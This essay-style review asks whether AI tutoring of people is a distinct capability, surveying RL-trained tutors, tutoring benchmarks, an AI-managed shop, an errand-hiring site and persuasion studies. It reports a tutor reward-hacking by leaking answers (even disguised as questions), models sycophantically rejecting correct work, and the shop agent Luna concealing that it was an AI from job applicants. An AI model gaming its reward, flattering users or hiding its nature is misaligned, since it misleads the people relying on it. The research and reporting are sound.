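A teacher can improve its guess about what the learner believes while teaching. *Becoming the Expert* (2015) describes a system that teaches people to classify images. It shows an image, asks the learner what it is, and updates its estimate of the learner's beliefs before giving the answer. The second set of subtraction problems served the same purpose by showing whether Max was swapping digits or borrowing carelessly. The procedure isn't specific to people. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Novel and optimized mouse behavior enabled by fully autonomous HABITS*, used a machine-teaching algorithm to choose stimuli for mice living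 in automated training cages, and report that it made training more efficient.

So the learner model needs dividing further, into a general method of probing a learner and revising one's estimate, and the facts about people that this method uncovers, such as how few memories they consult. Probing also works best when the teacher already knows what kind of learner it has and only needs to fill in the details. Twenty answers may be enough to estimate how noisy someone's memory is, but they would hardly be enough to discover from scratch that people judge new cases by comparing them with remembered ones.

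A teacher can work without knowing A. Zhu and colleagues describe treating the student as a black box, which means trying a lesson, seeing how well the student does, and trying another. This is practical for software. Nobody can work out on paper what a large language model will conclude from 20 examples, but one can run it, check the result, and start again with an identical copy. A pupil who has sat through a bad lesson on fractions can't be reset in this way, so the black-box approach needs new pupils for each attempt, and every failed lesson wastes a pupil's time. Knowing A is therefore much more useful for teaching people than for teaching programs.

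If most of the work in teaching people is finding A, then most of that work produces knowledge of little use to a system that never deals with people. That supports the partial claim and, to some extent, the comparative one. It matters less if a rough guess at A is enough, and Zhu thinks that "a 'good enough' A is fine" for human students. The experiment with lines gives mixed evidence on whether a rough guess is enough, because the same wrong model produced both the evenly spread lesson, which worked, and the near clusters, which did harm.

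The argument is weakest in assuming that the learner model is replaceable. In Zhu's formula, the learner is a separate term, A, so a program can replace a person without changing anything else. A language model trained as a tutor has no such term. What it has learned about pupils may be mixed in with its general ability to explain and diagnose, so that training meant to improve one also changes the other. One can't tell from the formula whether that happens, and would have to train a model to teach one kind of learner and then test it on another. Researchers have begun to do this with models trained by reinforcement learning to teach other models.

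## The case that teaching needs a different training goal, not a separate ability

A view between these two holds that capable language models already have most of what teaching requires, including knowledge of the subject and the ability to find a pupil's mistake and explain it in several ways. On this view, they teach badly because developers train them to answer questions. If that is right, the training goal and the measure of success are what serve people, and the underlying abilities are the same ones an autonomous agent uses.

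Two papers from ETH Zurich come close to this view. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, call the shift from assistant to tutor "pedagogical alignment" and try to bring it about with a new reward. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, blame the usual training, in which models first learn from text where answers directly follow questions and are then rewarded for helping immediately. A question that only helps five turns later therefore earns no reward. Neither paper discusses whether teaching is useful only to people.

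Some evidence suggests that general-purpose models can already teach. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) compares them with people on a teaching task built around 20 graphs, or networks of linked points. Most of the models scored close to a mathematically ideal teacher, level with the better human participants. Retraining a model as a tutor also takes very little computation compared with creating a language model. A typical run by Macina, Kapur and Sachan took 10 to 12 hours on eight processors, not counting the machines that ran the simulated student and the judge. This suggests that the training mostly redirects abilities the model already has.

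### Rewarding a tutor for its student's answers

Reinforcement learning means letting a model try things, scoring the results, and making the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as the student. No people took part. Training worked like this:

1. The program picks a maths problem that the student solves between 1% and 60% of the time without help.
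2. Tutor and student discuss it for up to 16 turns. In half of the dialogues the student begins with an attempt, and in the other half the tutor begins.
3. The student answers the same problem several times, with the dialogue still in its context. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the dialogue and checks whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether its help was suitable. It makes each check twice, and one objection is enough to fail the dialogue.
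5. The program gives the whole dialogue a single reward. It does this for eight dialogues about the same problem, then adjusts the tutor to make its turns in the better ones more likely.

The reward is:

reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if the judge objects, otherwise 0)

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much an objection lowers the tutor's reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gets 90% right after a tutor states the answer and 60% right after a tutor gives only hints. If λ is 0, stating the answer earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to state the answer. If λ is 0.75, stating the answer draws an objection and earns only 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15, while hinting still earns 0.6. The two rewards are equal when λ is 0.3, and above that the tutor learns to hint.

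Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor at each of several weights and tested them on 500 new problems, using a different model as the judge:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues in which the tutor leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
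| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor usually gave the answer away, sometimes disguised as a question such as "2+3=?". A penalty weight (λ) of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and lowered the student's score by only about five points. Beyond that, when the tutor leaked less, the student generally solved fewer problems. The tutor trained with λ = 1.25 did better on both measures than the one trained with λ = 1, so small differences between neighbouring rows probably mean little.

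Compared with the original model in the first row, the tutor trained with λ = 0.5 leaked slightly less, and its student improved almost three times as much. The original model was therefore tutoring well below its ability, and changing the reward was enough to improve it. LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a Google model specialised for tutoring, leaked in only 0.9% of dialogues, but its student's solve rate rose by just 4.3 points.

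The solve rate in this experiment is closer to assisted performance than to unaided learning, because the student attempts the same problem while it can still see the tutor's words. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would test, after a delay, whether the student can transfer what it learned, and that they have not tried their tutors with real students.

### Testing the student on a new problem

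Macina, Kapur and Sachan tried to make the reward measure something closer to learning. After the dialogue, their student gets a new problem that needs the same method. If the tutor helped with "m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, find m² − 2m + 1", the new problem might be to find r² − 5r + 10 when r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The first answer is 8 and the second is 14, so remembering the first doesn't help. The program also blanks out everything the tutor said, so the student sees only its own side of the conversation.

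They added two pass-or-fail conditions, which they call gates. A judge checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not give away the solution. If either check fails, the tutor gets a small fixed penalty no matter how well the student does. They used this method to train a family of tutors called Eduardo.

One might expect the new test to make the gate against giving answers unnecessary, since a tutor no longer gains anything by telling. But when they trained their smallest tutor without the gates, it handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, against 31% with them. The student's improvement was almost the same in both cases, at 0.23 and 0.25 of the room it had to improve. Telling had stopped being profitable, but it was not costly either, and in their words "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". (They trained only one tutor for each condition, so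 the exact figures could shift in a repeat.)

Rewarding the student's later success did not by itself produce a tutor that held back answers, which is a problem for the idea that a tutor needs only the right training goal. The restraint came mainly from a rule the researchers wrote, based on a finding from research on human learning that people remember more of what they work out for themselves.

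The result also depends on what counts as handing over a solution. When Macina, Kapur and Sachan retested the 2025 tutor, it leaked the solution in 83% of dialogues. The untrained model it came from did so in 93%, although the earlier paper had reported 29.3% for that model. The prompts differed, but the newer judge is also stricter. It counts a leak if the tutor names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even inside a question. Leak rates from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly.

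### Whether more capable models teach better

If teaching mostly draws on general ability, more capable models should teach better when asked to. Three benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are relevant to this prediction, and each measures something different.

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, set seven tasks. Some test whether a model can solve a maths problem, tell whether a pupil's solution is right, and find the first mistake. Others ask it to write the teacher's next reply in a real tutoring conversation, either with a short prompt or with detailed instructions to nudge pupils and ask guiding questions. A small model trained for the purpose compares each reply with the human teacher's. To check this scorer, they gave it 482 replies by novice teachers alongside improved versions by experts, and it preferred the expert's version 84% of the time. These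 are some of the results for models from 2024:

| Model | Problems solved | Reply preferred to the teacher's, short prompt | Reply preferred to the teacher's, teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |

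The scorer rated replies from the model that solved the fewest problems as highly as those from the model that solved the most. Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers had specialised for solving problems, solved them well but tutored very badly. Newer models do well on the tasks other than solving. Macina, Kapur and Sachan report average scores of 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.79 for their largest Eduardo tutor, which has 27 billion parameters, across the tests of understanding pupils and replying to them.

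*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores a teacher by its student's exam results. The teacher sees a list of topics from the syllabus for the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, but not the exam questions. Every teacher has the same student, Qwen2.5-7B, which answers the questions before the lesson and again afterwards with the lesson in its context. In mathematics, the student got 60.5% right with no help and 64.9% when it saw only the list of topics. It got 66.5% after a lesson from another copy of the same model, 67.6% after lessons from GPT-5, and 67.7% after lessons from Gemini 3 Pro. The best teacher was Qwen3-235B, whose lessons raised the student's score to 68.2%.

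Replacing a small teacher with one of the strongest models available at the time raised the student's score by about one percentage point. The gap between the best and worst teachers was fewer than three of the 166 questions. General ability may hardly matter for teaching, or this student may have been unable to use a better lesson.

Results in other subjects make the second explanation more plausible. The student's physics score fell by 5.2 points when it saw the list of topics and by 3.1 points after a lesson from GPT-5. In chemistry, it fell by 5.2 and 5.7 points respectively. The drop after seeing only a list of topics makes this student a questionable measure of teaching. In mathematics, GPT-5's lessons raised the score by 7.1 points without example problems but by only 4.1 with them. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to teachers correcting mistakes in the examples and neglecting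 the underlying ideas. They conclude that teaching is a distinct dimension of what models can do, but they do not compare the lessons with the teachers' own exam scores, which is necessary to separate teaching from solving.

### When a student insists that correct work is wrong

The most recent benchmark, *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), gave 13 models 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. It then showed the models students' solutions to check. Some solutions contained one mistake, and the student asked only whether the work was correct. Others were entirely correct, but the student was sure they were wrong. This student wrote that their friends, professor and the textbook's answer key all got a different result, and asked the model not to say that the work looked right.

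The models found between 90% and 100% of the inserted mistakes. This was an easy test, since the solutions were neatly typed and the mistake was nearly always in the first or second step. The models differed much more in whether they confirmed correct work:

| Model | Problems solved | Correct work confirmed despite the student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
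| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna solved far fewer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro but accepted correct solutions more often. Models rejected correct solutions even to problems they had solved themselves, at rates from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash).

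Apostolakis and colleagues treat this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. They did not ask a neutral question about the same correct work, so they can't rule out that some models find fault with students' solutions however they are asked. The student's message also contains evidence, since a conflicting answer key is a good reason to check the work again. But a tutor that can solve the problem should be able to recheck the work and say that it is right.

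The models received no instructions about tutoring, so a few sentences in the prompt might remove much of the difference. The skill of standing by correct work is also not specific to teaching. An agent repairing software overnight has to keep a correct result when a misleading log entry or a message from another agent contradicts it. Training models to stand by a pupil's correct work might well benefit agents too, though Apostolakis and colleagues did not test this.

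### Four findings that are easy to confuse

Researchers have reported that models with higher problem-solving scores also score higher at teaching, that solving skill is necessary but not sufficient for teaching, that specialising in teaching reduces solving skill, and that a prompt can get a model to teach. These claims rest on different evidence and have different consequences, though each can sound like an answer to whether teaching is separable from general ability.

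Whether teaching scores rise with solving scores depends on the measure. In tests by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the student's solve rate rose by 5.2 points with an untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 tutor and by 38.7 points with the 72-billion-parameter version. But the larger model also gave away the answer in 61% of dialogues, against 35% for the smaller one, so some of its apparent advantage in teaching comes from telling the student the answer more reliably. In MathTutorBench, solving scores and reply quality under the short prompt were almost unrelated across the eight models. As with Chandar's observation about new models, even a strong correlation would not show that training a tutor improves an agent.

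Liu, Wang and Zhang (2025) claim in *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* that being able to solve problems is necessary but not sufficient for teaching. They tested how well models answered illustrated school science questions and how well the models explained them. CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly, but its explanations averaged only 2.3 out of 5. GPT-4o answered 87% and averaged 4.9. Liu and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the questions in training, which would make CogVLM2 a weaker solver than it appears. GPT-4o, playing a pupil, also scored all the explanations, including its own. Still, Qwen2.5-Math had an even larger gap in the other benchmark, so solving ability does seem insufficient for teaching. It is necessary for teaching in the ordinary sense, because a tutor that can't solve a problem can't reliably tell a pupil's good idea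 from a bad one, although Llama 3.2 3B showed that it isn't necessary for a good teaching score.

Some early systems became worse at solving problems when they were trained to teach, but the loss seems to come from the training method. SocraticLM began as Qwen2.5-Math, and training it on tutoring dialogues raised its replies from 6% to 39% on the MathTutorBench measure while its solving fell from 88% to 73%. If every improvement in tutoring made a model a worse solver, that would support the comparative claim, because people would gain while autonomous systems lost. However, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that imitating good tutoring dialogues lowered their model's score on a set of competition problems by 9.4 points, while one of their tutors trained by reinforcement learning lost only 1.8. The largest Eduardo tutor lost nothing on MathTutorBench's solving task.

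The reinforcement-learning tutors did not get noticeably better at solving problems either, which is modest support for the premise that learning to teach does not improve anything else a model does alone. They also did not get better at finding pupils' mistakes. The original model scored 0.39 at locating the first error, and the 2025 tutors scored 0.35 or 0.36. The training changed what the tutors did about a mistake more than their ability to find one, as the goal-based view predicts. Because diagnosis did not improve, these experiments provide little evidence about whether better diagnosis would carry over to an agent checking its own work. None of them tested long autonomous tasks.

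The best evidence that a prompt can bring out a model's teaching ability comes from TutorMoments, a newer benchmark in which models take over from human tutors in reconstructed conversations with a simulated student. Macina, Kapur and Sachan ran several models on it twice, first with a plain prompt and then with one that stated the marking criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.48 to 0.92 on rigour, which includes asking students to justify their answers, and from 0.67 to 0.97 on not helping too much. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 0.40 to 0.79 on rigour. Telling a model the marking criteria makes the test easier, but a model could not follow them unless it already had most of the skill. Prompts helped some weaker or more specialised models much less, and the scores for SocraticLM and Qwen2.5-Math did not change.

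This last finding matters most for differential development. If a general model teaches because a paragraph of instructions tells it to, it will give answers instead when that paragraph is left out. A company that releases a model because it teaches well also releases its other abilities. Training a model to teach makes the behaviour more durable, and the Eduardo tutor scored well on TutorMoments under the plain prompt. But its weights are public, and someone could presumably retrain it to give answers at a similarly low cost.

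### Manner and effect

A sceptic can object that most of these scores measure how a tutor talks, not whether anyone learns. *PEARL* (2026), for instance, describes training a tutor on a judge's marks for qualities such as Socratic guidance and emotional support. The scorer in MathTutorBench was trained on pairs of replies in which the better one asked a guiding question or had more of the listed features. That would explain how Llama 3.2 3B could match LearnLM. When a pupil had already proposed a wrong answer, Llama found the right one only 13% of the time, against 74% for LearnLM, but it could still ask questions that looked like a good teacher's.

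Rules about how a tutor teaches can also penalise methods that work. A judge looking for leaked answers would fail a tutor that gave a beginner a worked example of the problem at hand. The rules for Eduardo partly allow worked examples, because the tutor may demonstrate a method on a different problem if the student is stuck. But a tutor marked down for every explanation could learn to ask beginners questions when they need to be shown how to solve the problem.

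TeachBench and the Eduardo experiments instead measure the effect on the student, but their measures hardly distinguish good tutors from bad ones. On the Eduardo test, competent tutors produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, while two tutors that gave away the solution in more than 80% of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Macina, Kapur and Sachan therefore base their claims about quality on outside benchmarks, which mostly score the manner of teaching. If the simulated student is a fair stand-in for a person, manner matters much less than the rubrics imply. Otherwise, the experiments don't measure any effect that applies to people.

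Only studies with people can settle this, and there are few of them. The results of one, reported in *StudentSim* (2026), favoured a chess tutor trained against a purpose-built simulated student over two alternatives. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured whether people learned, and one of those ten tested transfer to new material or retention after a delay. Adak and colleagues note that many of the other studies never claimed to show learning. Even so, the goal-based view has good evidence that models can act like teachers when asked, and much less that people learn more when they do.

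A better measure of success would also have to cover more than a single lesson. The largest Eduardo tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their answers, from 9% to 22% of its moves, although this was not part of the reward. But it stopped setting students independent work. Gradually withdrawing help benefits students over many problems, and the tutor was rewarded after one. To reward a tutor for what people can do next month, a developer would need to know how quickly they forget and when they are ready to work alone. On this view, much of the knowledge specific to people belongs in the measure of success, which a developer can change without changing the model's abilities.

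## The case that autonomous agents need to instruct people

An autonomous agent may still depend on people for physical work. Suppose a factory puts an AI agent in charge of its pumps. The agent can read every circuit diagram on the site, but it can't touch a relay. If a pump stops because of a faulty relay, the agent has to ask someone to fix it, and whether the pump runs again depends partly on how well that person understands the request. The agent is still autonomous, since it directs the person and not the other way round.

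An agent might need people for reasons other than lacking a body. It may be unable to get into a locked room or connect to an old machine. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, also points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so any contract it makes has to belong to someone else.

If agents have to work through people, explaining things well serves the agents' own goals. A worker who can hold about four new things in mind will probably make mistakes with a twelve-step instruction, and an agent that knew this could send the steps a few at a time. Knowledge of human limits would then help an autonomous system finish its tasks, which would refute both the partial claim and the strict one. The JURIST commentary comes close to saying that agents have to work through people when it describes a marketplace "built to rent it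 a body", but it is about law and doesn't discuss teaching. The claim that agents achieve more when they understand people better needs separate evidence.

### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a payment card, internet access and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed applicants by phone. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers to run the shop floor, and that Andon Labs formally employs them. Luna therefore depends on the workers for physical work and on the company for legal standing.

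The model behind Luna has changed. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the company would switch to newer models as they came out. Accounts from August differ on whether Luna was then running on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December a screen in the shop displayed the name Claude Fable 5.2.

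Luna's instructions to its staff have been understandable but often wrong. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays an interview with a clerk, Felix Carson. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photos of the shop floor, and asked him to remove it. It also asked him to check things in the back when that would have left the shop unattended, and he sometimes ignored it. Carson called Luna a "decent manager", but also said it was "almost like I'm running the store". Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, describes staff putting price tags on the goods even though Luna's plan was for customers to ask for every price by telephone. Luna lacked information about the shop, and the workers' judgement made up for some of that. A better model of how people learn would not have prevented any of these mistakes.

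In August, Luna became the first AI manager to fire a person, as far as Andon Labs knows. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna had written a policy that three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would trigger a formal warning, but then lost track of it. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says that Luna spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

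The extra training is the closest this example comes to teaching, but it evidently didn't solve the problem, since few people are late because they don't know when their shift starts. The lost policy matters more, because the argument that teaching serves only people relied on agents being able to save something to a file and read it back unchanged. Luna didn't look up its own policy until someone prompted it to. Agents may therefore have some use for reminders, but little use for a schedule based on how people forget.

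By mid-September, Schäfer reports, the shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000 and had spent about $26,000 on running the AI alone. Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. The shop shows that an agent can hire people and direct them for months. But with only one Luna and one shop, it is impossible to tell whether clearer explanations would have earned more money.

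### Hiring people by the errand

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by location and price, or post tasks. The worker typically sends a photo as proof, and the site releases the payment once the agent accepts the proof. Tasks have included holding up a sign in public, checking that a shop's address exists, and finding a tree that looks dry and watering it.

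Far more people have signed up for RentAHuman than agents have hired through it. In March, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reported more than 590,000 registered people and 11,300 open bounties. A co-founder said about 5,500 jobs had been completed, or one for every 107 people registered. By July the platform claimed 776,000 sign-ups. Because signing up is free, the sign-up numbers reflect people's curiosity or need for money and are very weak evidence of demand from agents.

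Most of the tasks may not originate with agents. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of 303 bounties (32.7%) came through channels meant for software. People presumably typed in many of the others, and a task sent through a software channel may still have been a person's idea. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that an agent offered WIRED reporter Reece Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. According to Becher, Rogers found human founders micromanaging the supposedly autonomous agents to promote their companies.

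None of these errands needs much explaining, since anyone can water a tree after reading one sentence. RentAHuman is evidence that agents, or the people behind them, occasionally need someone to do a physical task, but it gives little evidence that they need to understand that person the way a teacher understands a student.

### Novices in a laboratory

Skilled work is a better test, because a novice can easily fail at it even with correct advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of AI guidance for laboratory work, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks in molecular biology. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from OpenAI, Google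 DeepMind and Anthropic. Everyone received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three tasks that made up the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

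Some results suggest that AI helped people get further. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its own summary.) They estimate from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

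The participants' experience may explain why the effect wasn't larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some manual skills better from a demonstration than from text. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake that novices would struggle to notice. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, so the models advised them without seeing their work. Participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

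The trial may understate what an agent could achieve with the same novices. The participants decided what to ask, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices may not know which follow-up questions they need. An agent in charge of the work could insist on a photo after every step without waiting for a question. But the trial provides little evidence about teaching, because the AI group had the models available in every session, so it measured only their assisted performance.

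The trial's models are also old by now. One of the organisers, writing for the AI evaluator METR, notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and proposes repeating such trials about every six months. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, reports a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models working alone. An agent would therefore do better to solve such problems itself, and would have reason to instruct people mostly when it needs physical work done or a person's signature.

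### When an agent would want people to learn

A defender of the strict claim can say that all this is instructing rather than teaching. That is right for one-off errands, because the agent gains nothing if the person who watered the tree remembers how.

Repeated skilled work is different. Suppose again that dictating a pump repair takes 10 minutes and teaching it takes 40, and that a trained worker then does each later repair alone in 5 minutes. For n repairs by the same worker, the times are:

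- Dictating: 10n minutes
- Teaching: 40 + 5(n − 1) minutes

Dictating and teaching both take 70 minutes for seven repairs, and from the eighth onwards teaching is quicker. An agent should therefore teach a worker it will have all year, but dictate if it hires a different stranger for every repair. Staff turnover can make dictating quicker. If there is a one-in-five chance that the worker leaves after each repair, they will do five repairs on average, which would take 50 minutes by dictating and 60 by teaching.

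An agent also has less reason to teach than a human supervisor does. Supervisors who train an assistant free up their own time, but an agent can talk many workers through the same repair at once, a thousand times over, for only the cost of running the model. Teaching saves only the worker's time. The agent can also hire people who already have the skill, as Luna did when it turned down computer science students for lacking retail experience.

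On the other hand, a worker who can't do anything without the agent is a problem when the agent is unavailable. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy something at Andon Market in June while Luna was offline. The employee wasn't authorised to take their money, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. Capable workers can also overrule a bad instruction, as the staff did with the price tags. An agent that makes mistakes could gain a lot from people who know the job well enough to notice them. Still, neither Andon Market nor RentAHuman offers a clear case of an agent teaching someone a lasting skill because it would be useful later.

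The partial claim is doubtful even if agents never teach. Giving good instructions requires much of what a tutor knows about people, such as how many steps they can keep in mind and which mistakes beginners make. If training an AI to tutor improves that knowledge, an agent could benefit from it even if the workers it instructs learn nothing.

### Persuading people

Sometimes an agent needs people's agreement more than their understanding. Knowing what people believe helps an agent persuade them, just as knowing why Max gets his subtraction wrong helps a tutor teach him. To fill its vacancies, Luna relied on a prediction about what applicants would think. It sometimes didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, explaining that saying so in a job listing would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants".

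Knowing a person in detail may matter less for persuading them than one would expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The gains came largely from filling the conversation with information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

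This is a problem for anyone who hopes to develop teaching without helping agents. Tutors and persuaders both benefit from being able to find relevant facts and explain them clearly, and a persuader can ignore whether the facts are right. It is less damaging to the partial claim, because the part of teaching that seems most specific to people, a model of the particular learner, contributed little to persuasion. Political opinions may be a special case, though. Someone who wants to call an electrician instead of buying a new relay probably has one particular worry, and an agent that identified it could address it.

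### If robots do the physical work

Someone who thinks teaching serves only people can reply that agents will need people for physical work only until robots are good enough. In Acemoglu and colleagues' imagined Aviation Maintenance Automator, robots eventually replace the technicians. Petersson told *Fortune* that AI could already replace everyone in a vending-machine business, and guessed that it might take two years for a company like Walmart and five for health care. He thinks the speed depends on regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world. He joked that there is "no API for a coffee maker", meaning that software can't operate one directly. When it can, an agent will no longer need to instruct a barista to make coffee.

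Even with robots, an agent would lack legal standing and would need a person to act for it, but this requires the person's consent rather than their skill. Andon Labs signed the shop's lease without Luna having to teach anyone what a lease was. Agents may not always depend on people even for this. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1986, according to the JURIST commentary, that nothing in corporate law prevents computers from taking over a company completely.

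The reply is reasonable as a long-term prediction, but differential development is about which capabilities arrive first. If capable agents arrive well before capable robots, the agents will for a time be able to do most physical things only through people. Skill at instructing people would be most valuable to them during that time, which is also when developers would be deciding whether to build better AI teachers.

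### Where the four views disagree

The first view is that teaching people is useful only to people. The second treats teaching as one general skill with a replaceable learner model, the third puts the difference in the training goal, and the fourth holds that agents need to instruct people. Which of them is right depends on several factual questions:

- **Do techniques built around human memory also help machines?** The first view says they don't. The second expects them to help any machine with a similar weakness.
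- **Does a lesson for an AI model have to fit that particular model?** If any accurate lesson works equally well, the second view's general skill has little to do once the learner is a machine.
- **Does learning to teach make a model better at other things?** The first view needs the answer to be no. The third also expects little change.
- **Can one agent brief another just by copying its files?** If not, agents have some use for a teacher's judgement even when no people are involved.
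- **Do agents get more done when they understand people better?** The fourth view depends on this. One could test it by giving similar workers to agents that differ only in how well they explain.
- **Do tutors that succeed with simulated students also succeed with people?** If not, developers who follow the third view may be training their tutors towards the wrong goal.
- **Do people keep what an AI tutor teaches them?** Any of the four views could survive either answer, but the comparative claim fails if people learn nothing that lasts.

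## Whether review schedules built for human memory help train language models

A language model can lose knowledge stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, when developers train it further. Several groups have tried to prevent this with review schedules designed for people. The claim that teaching serves only people seems strongest for memory, because an agent can save what it needs to a file. But if these schedules work on models because they reflect how people forget, the claim is wrong even for memory.

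### How a model forgets

A developer can teach a model about recent events by continuing to train it on new text. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the new text more likely. That objective doesn't reward the model for keeping what it already knew, so the same adjustments can worsen its answers about older material, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a tiny model four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each time the model learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing old material into the new training. Before each new task, the researchers had a copy of the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew. When they added these examples to the training, the forgetting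 disappeared.

Replay works less well when a model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small model that has already trained on a huge amount of text has little room left and must overwrite something to learn more. In models with spare capacity, replay almost eliminated forgetting without a review schedule, because old material was present throughout training. A schedule is therefore most likely to help when the developer can replay only a little old material and has to choose which examples to bring back, and when.

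### A flashcard algorithm for training data

SuperMemo-2 is an algorithm for people who study with flashcards. The learner grades each attempt at recall from 0 to 5, and the program sets how many days to wait before showing the card again. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) apply the same rules to passages of training text, counting training steps instead of days, and call the method Spaced Repetition Training.

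For each passage, the program records the current gap between reviews, the number of successful reviews in a row, and an "ease factor" that starts at 2.5. It then works like this:

1. The program fills each training batch with passages that are due for review, up to a fifth of them old and the rest new.
2. It measures the model's perplexity on each passage, meaning how badly the model predicts the text. A perplexity of 50 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words each time.
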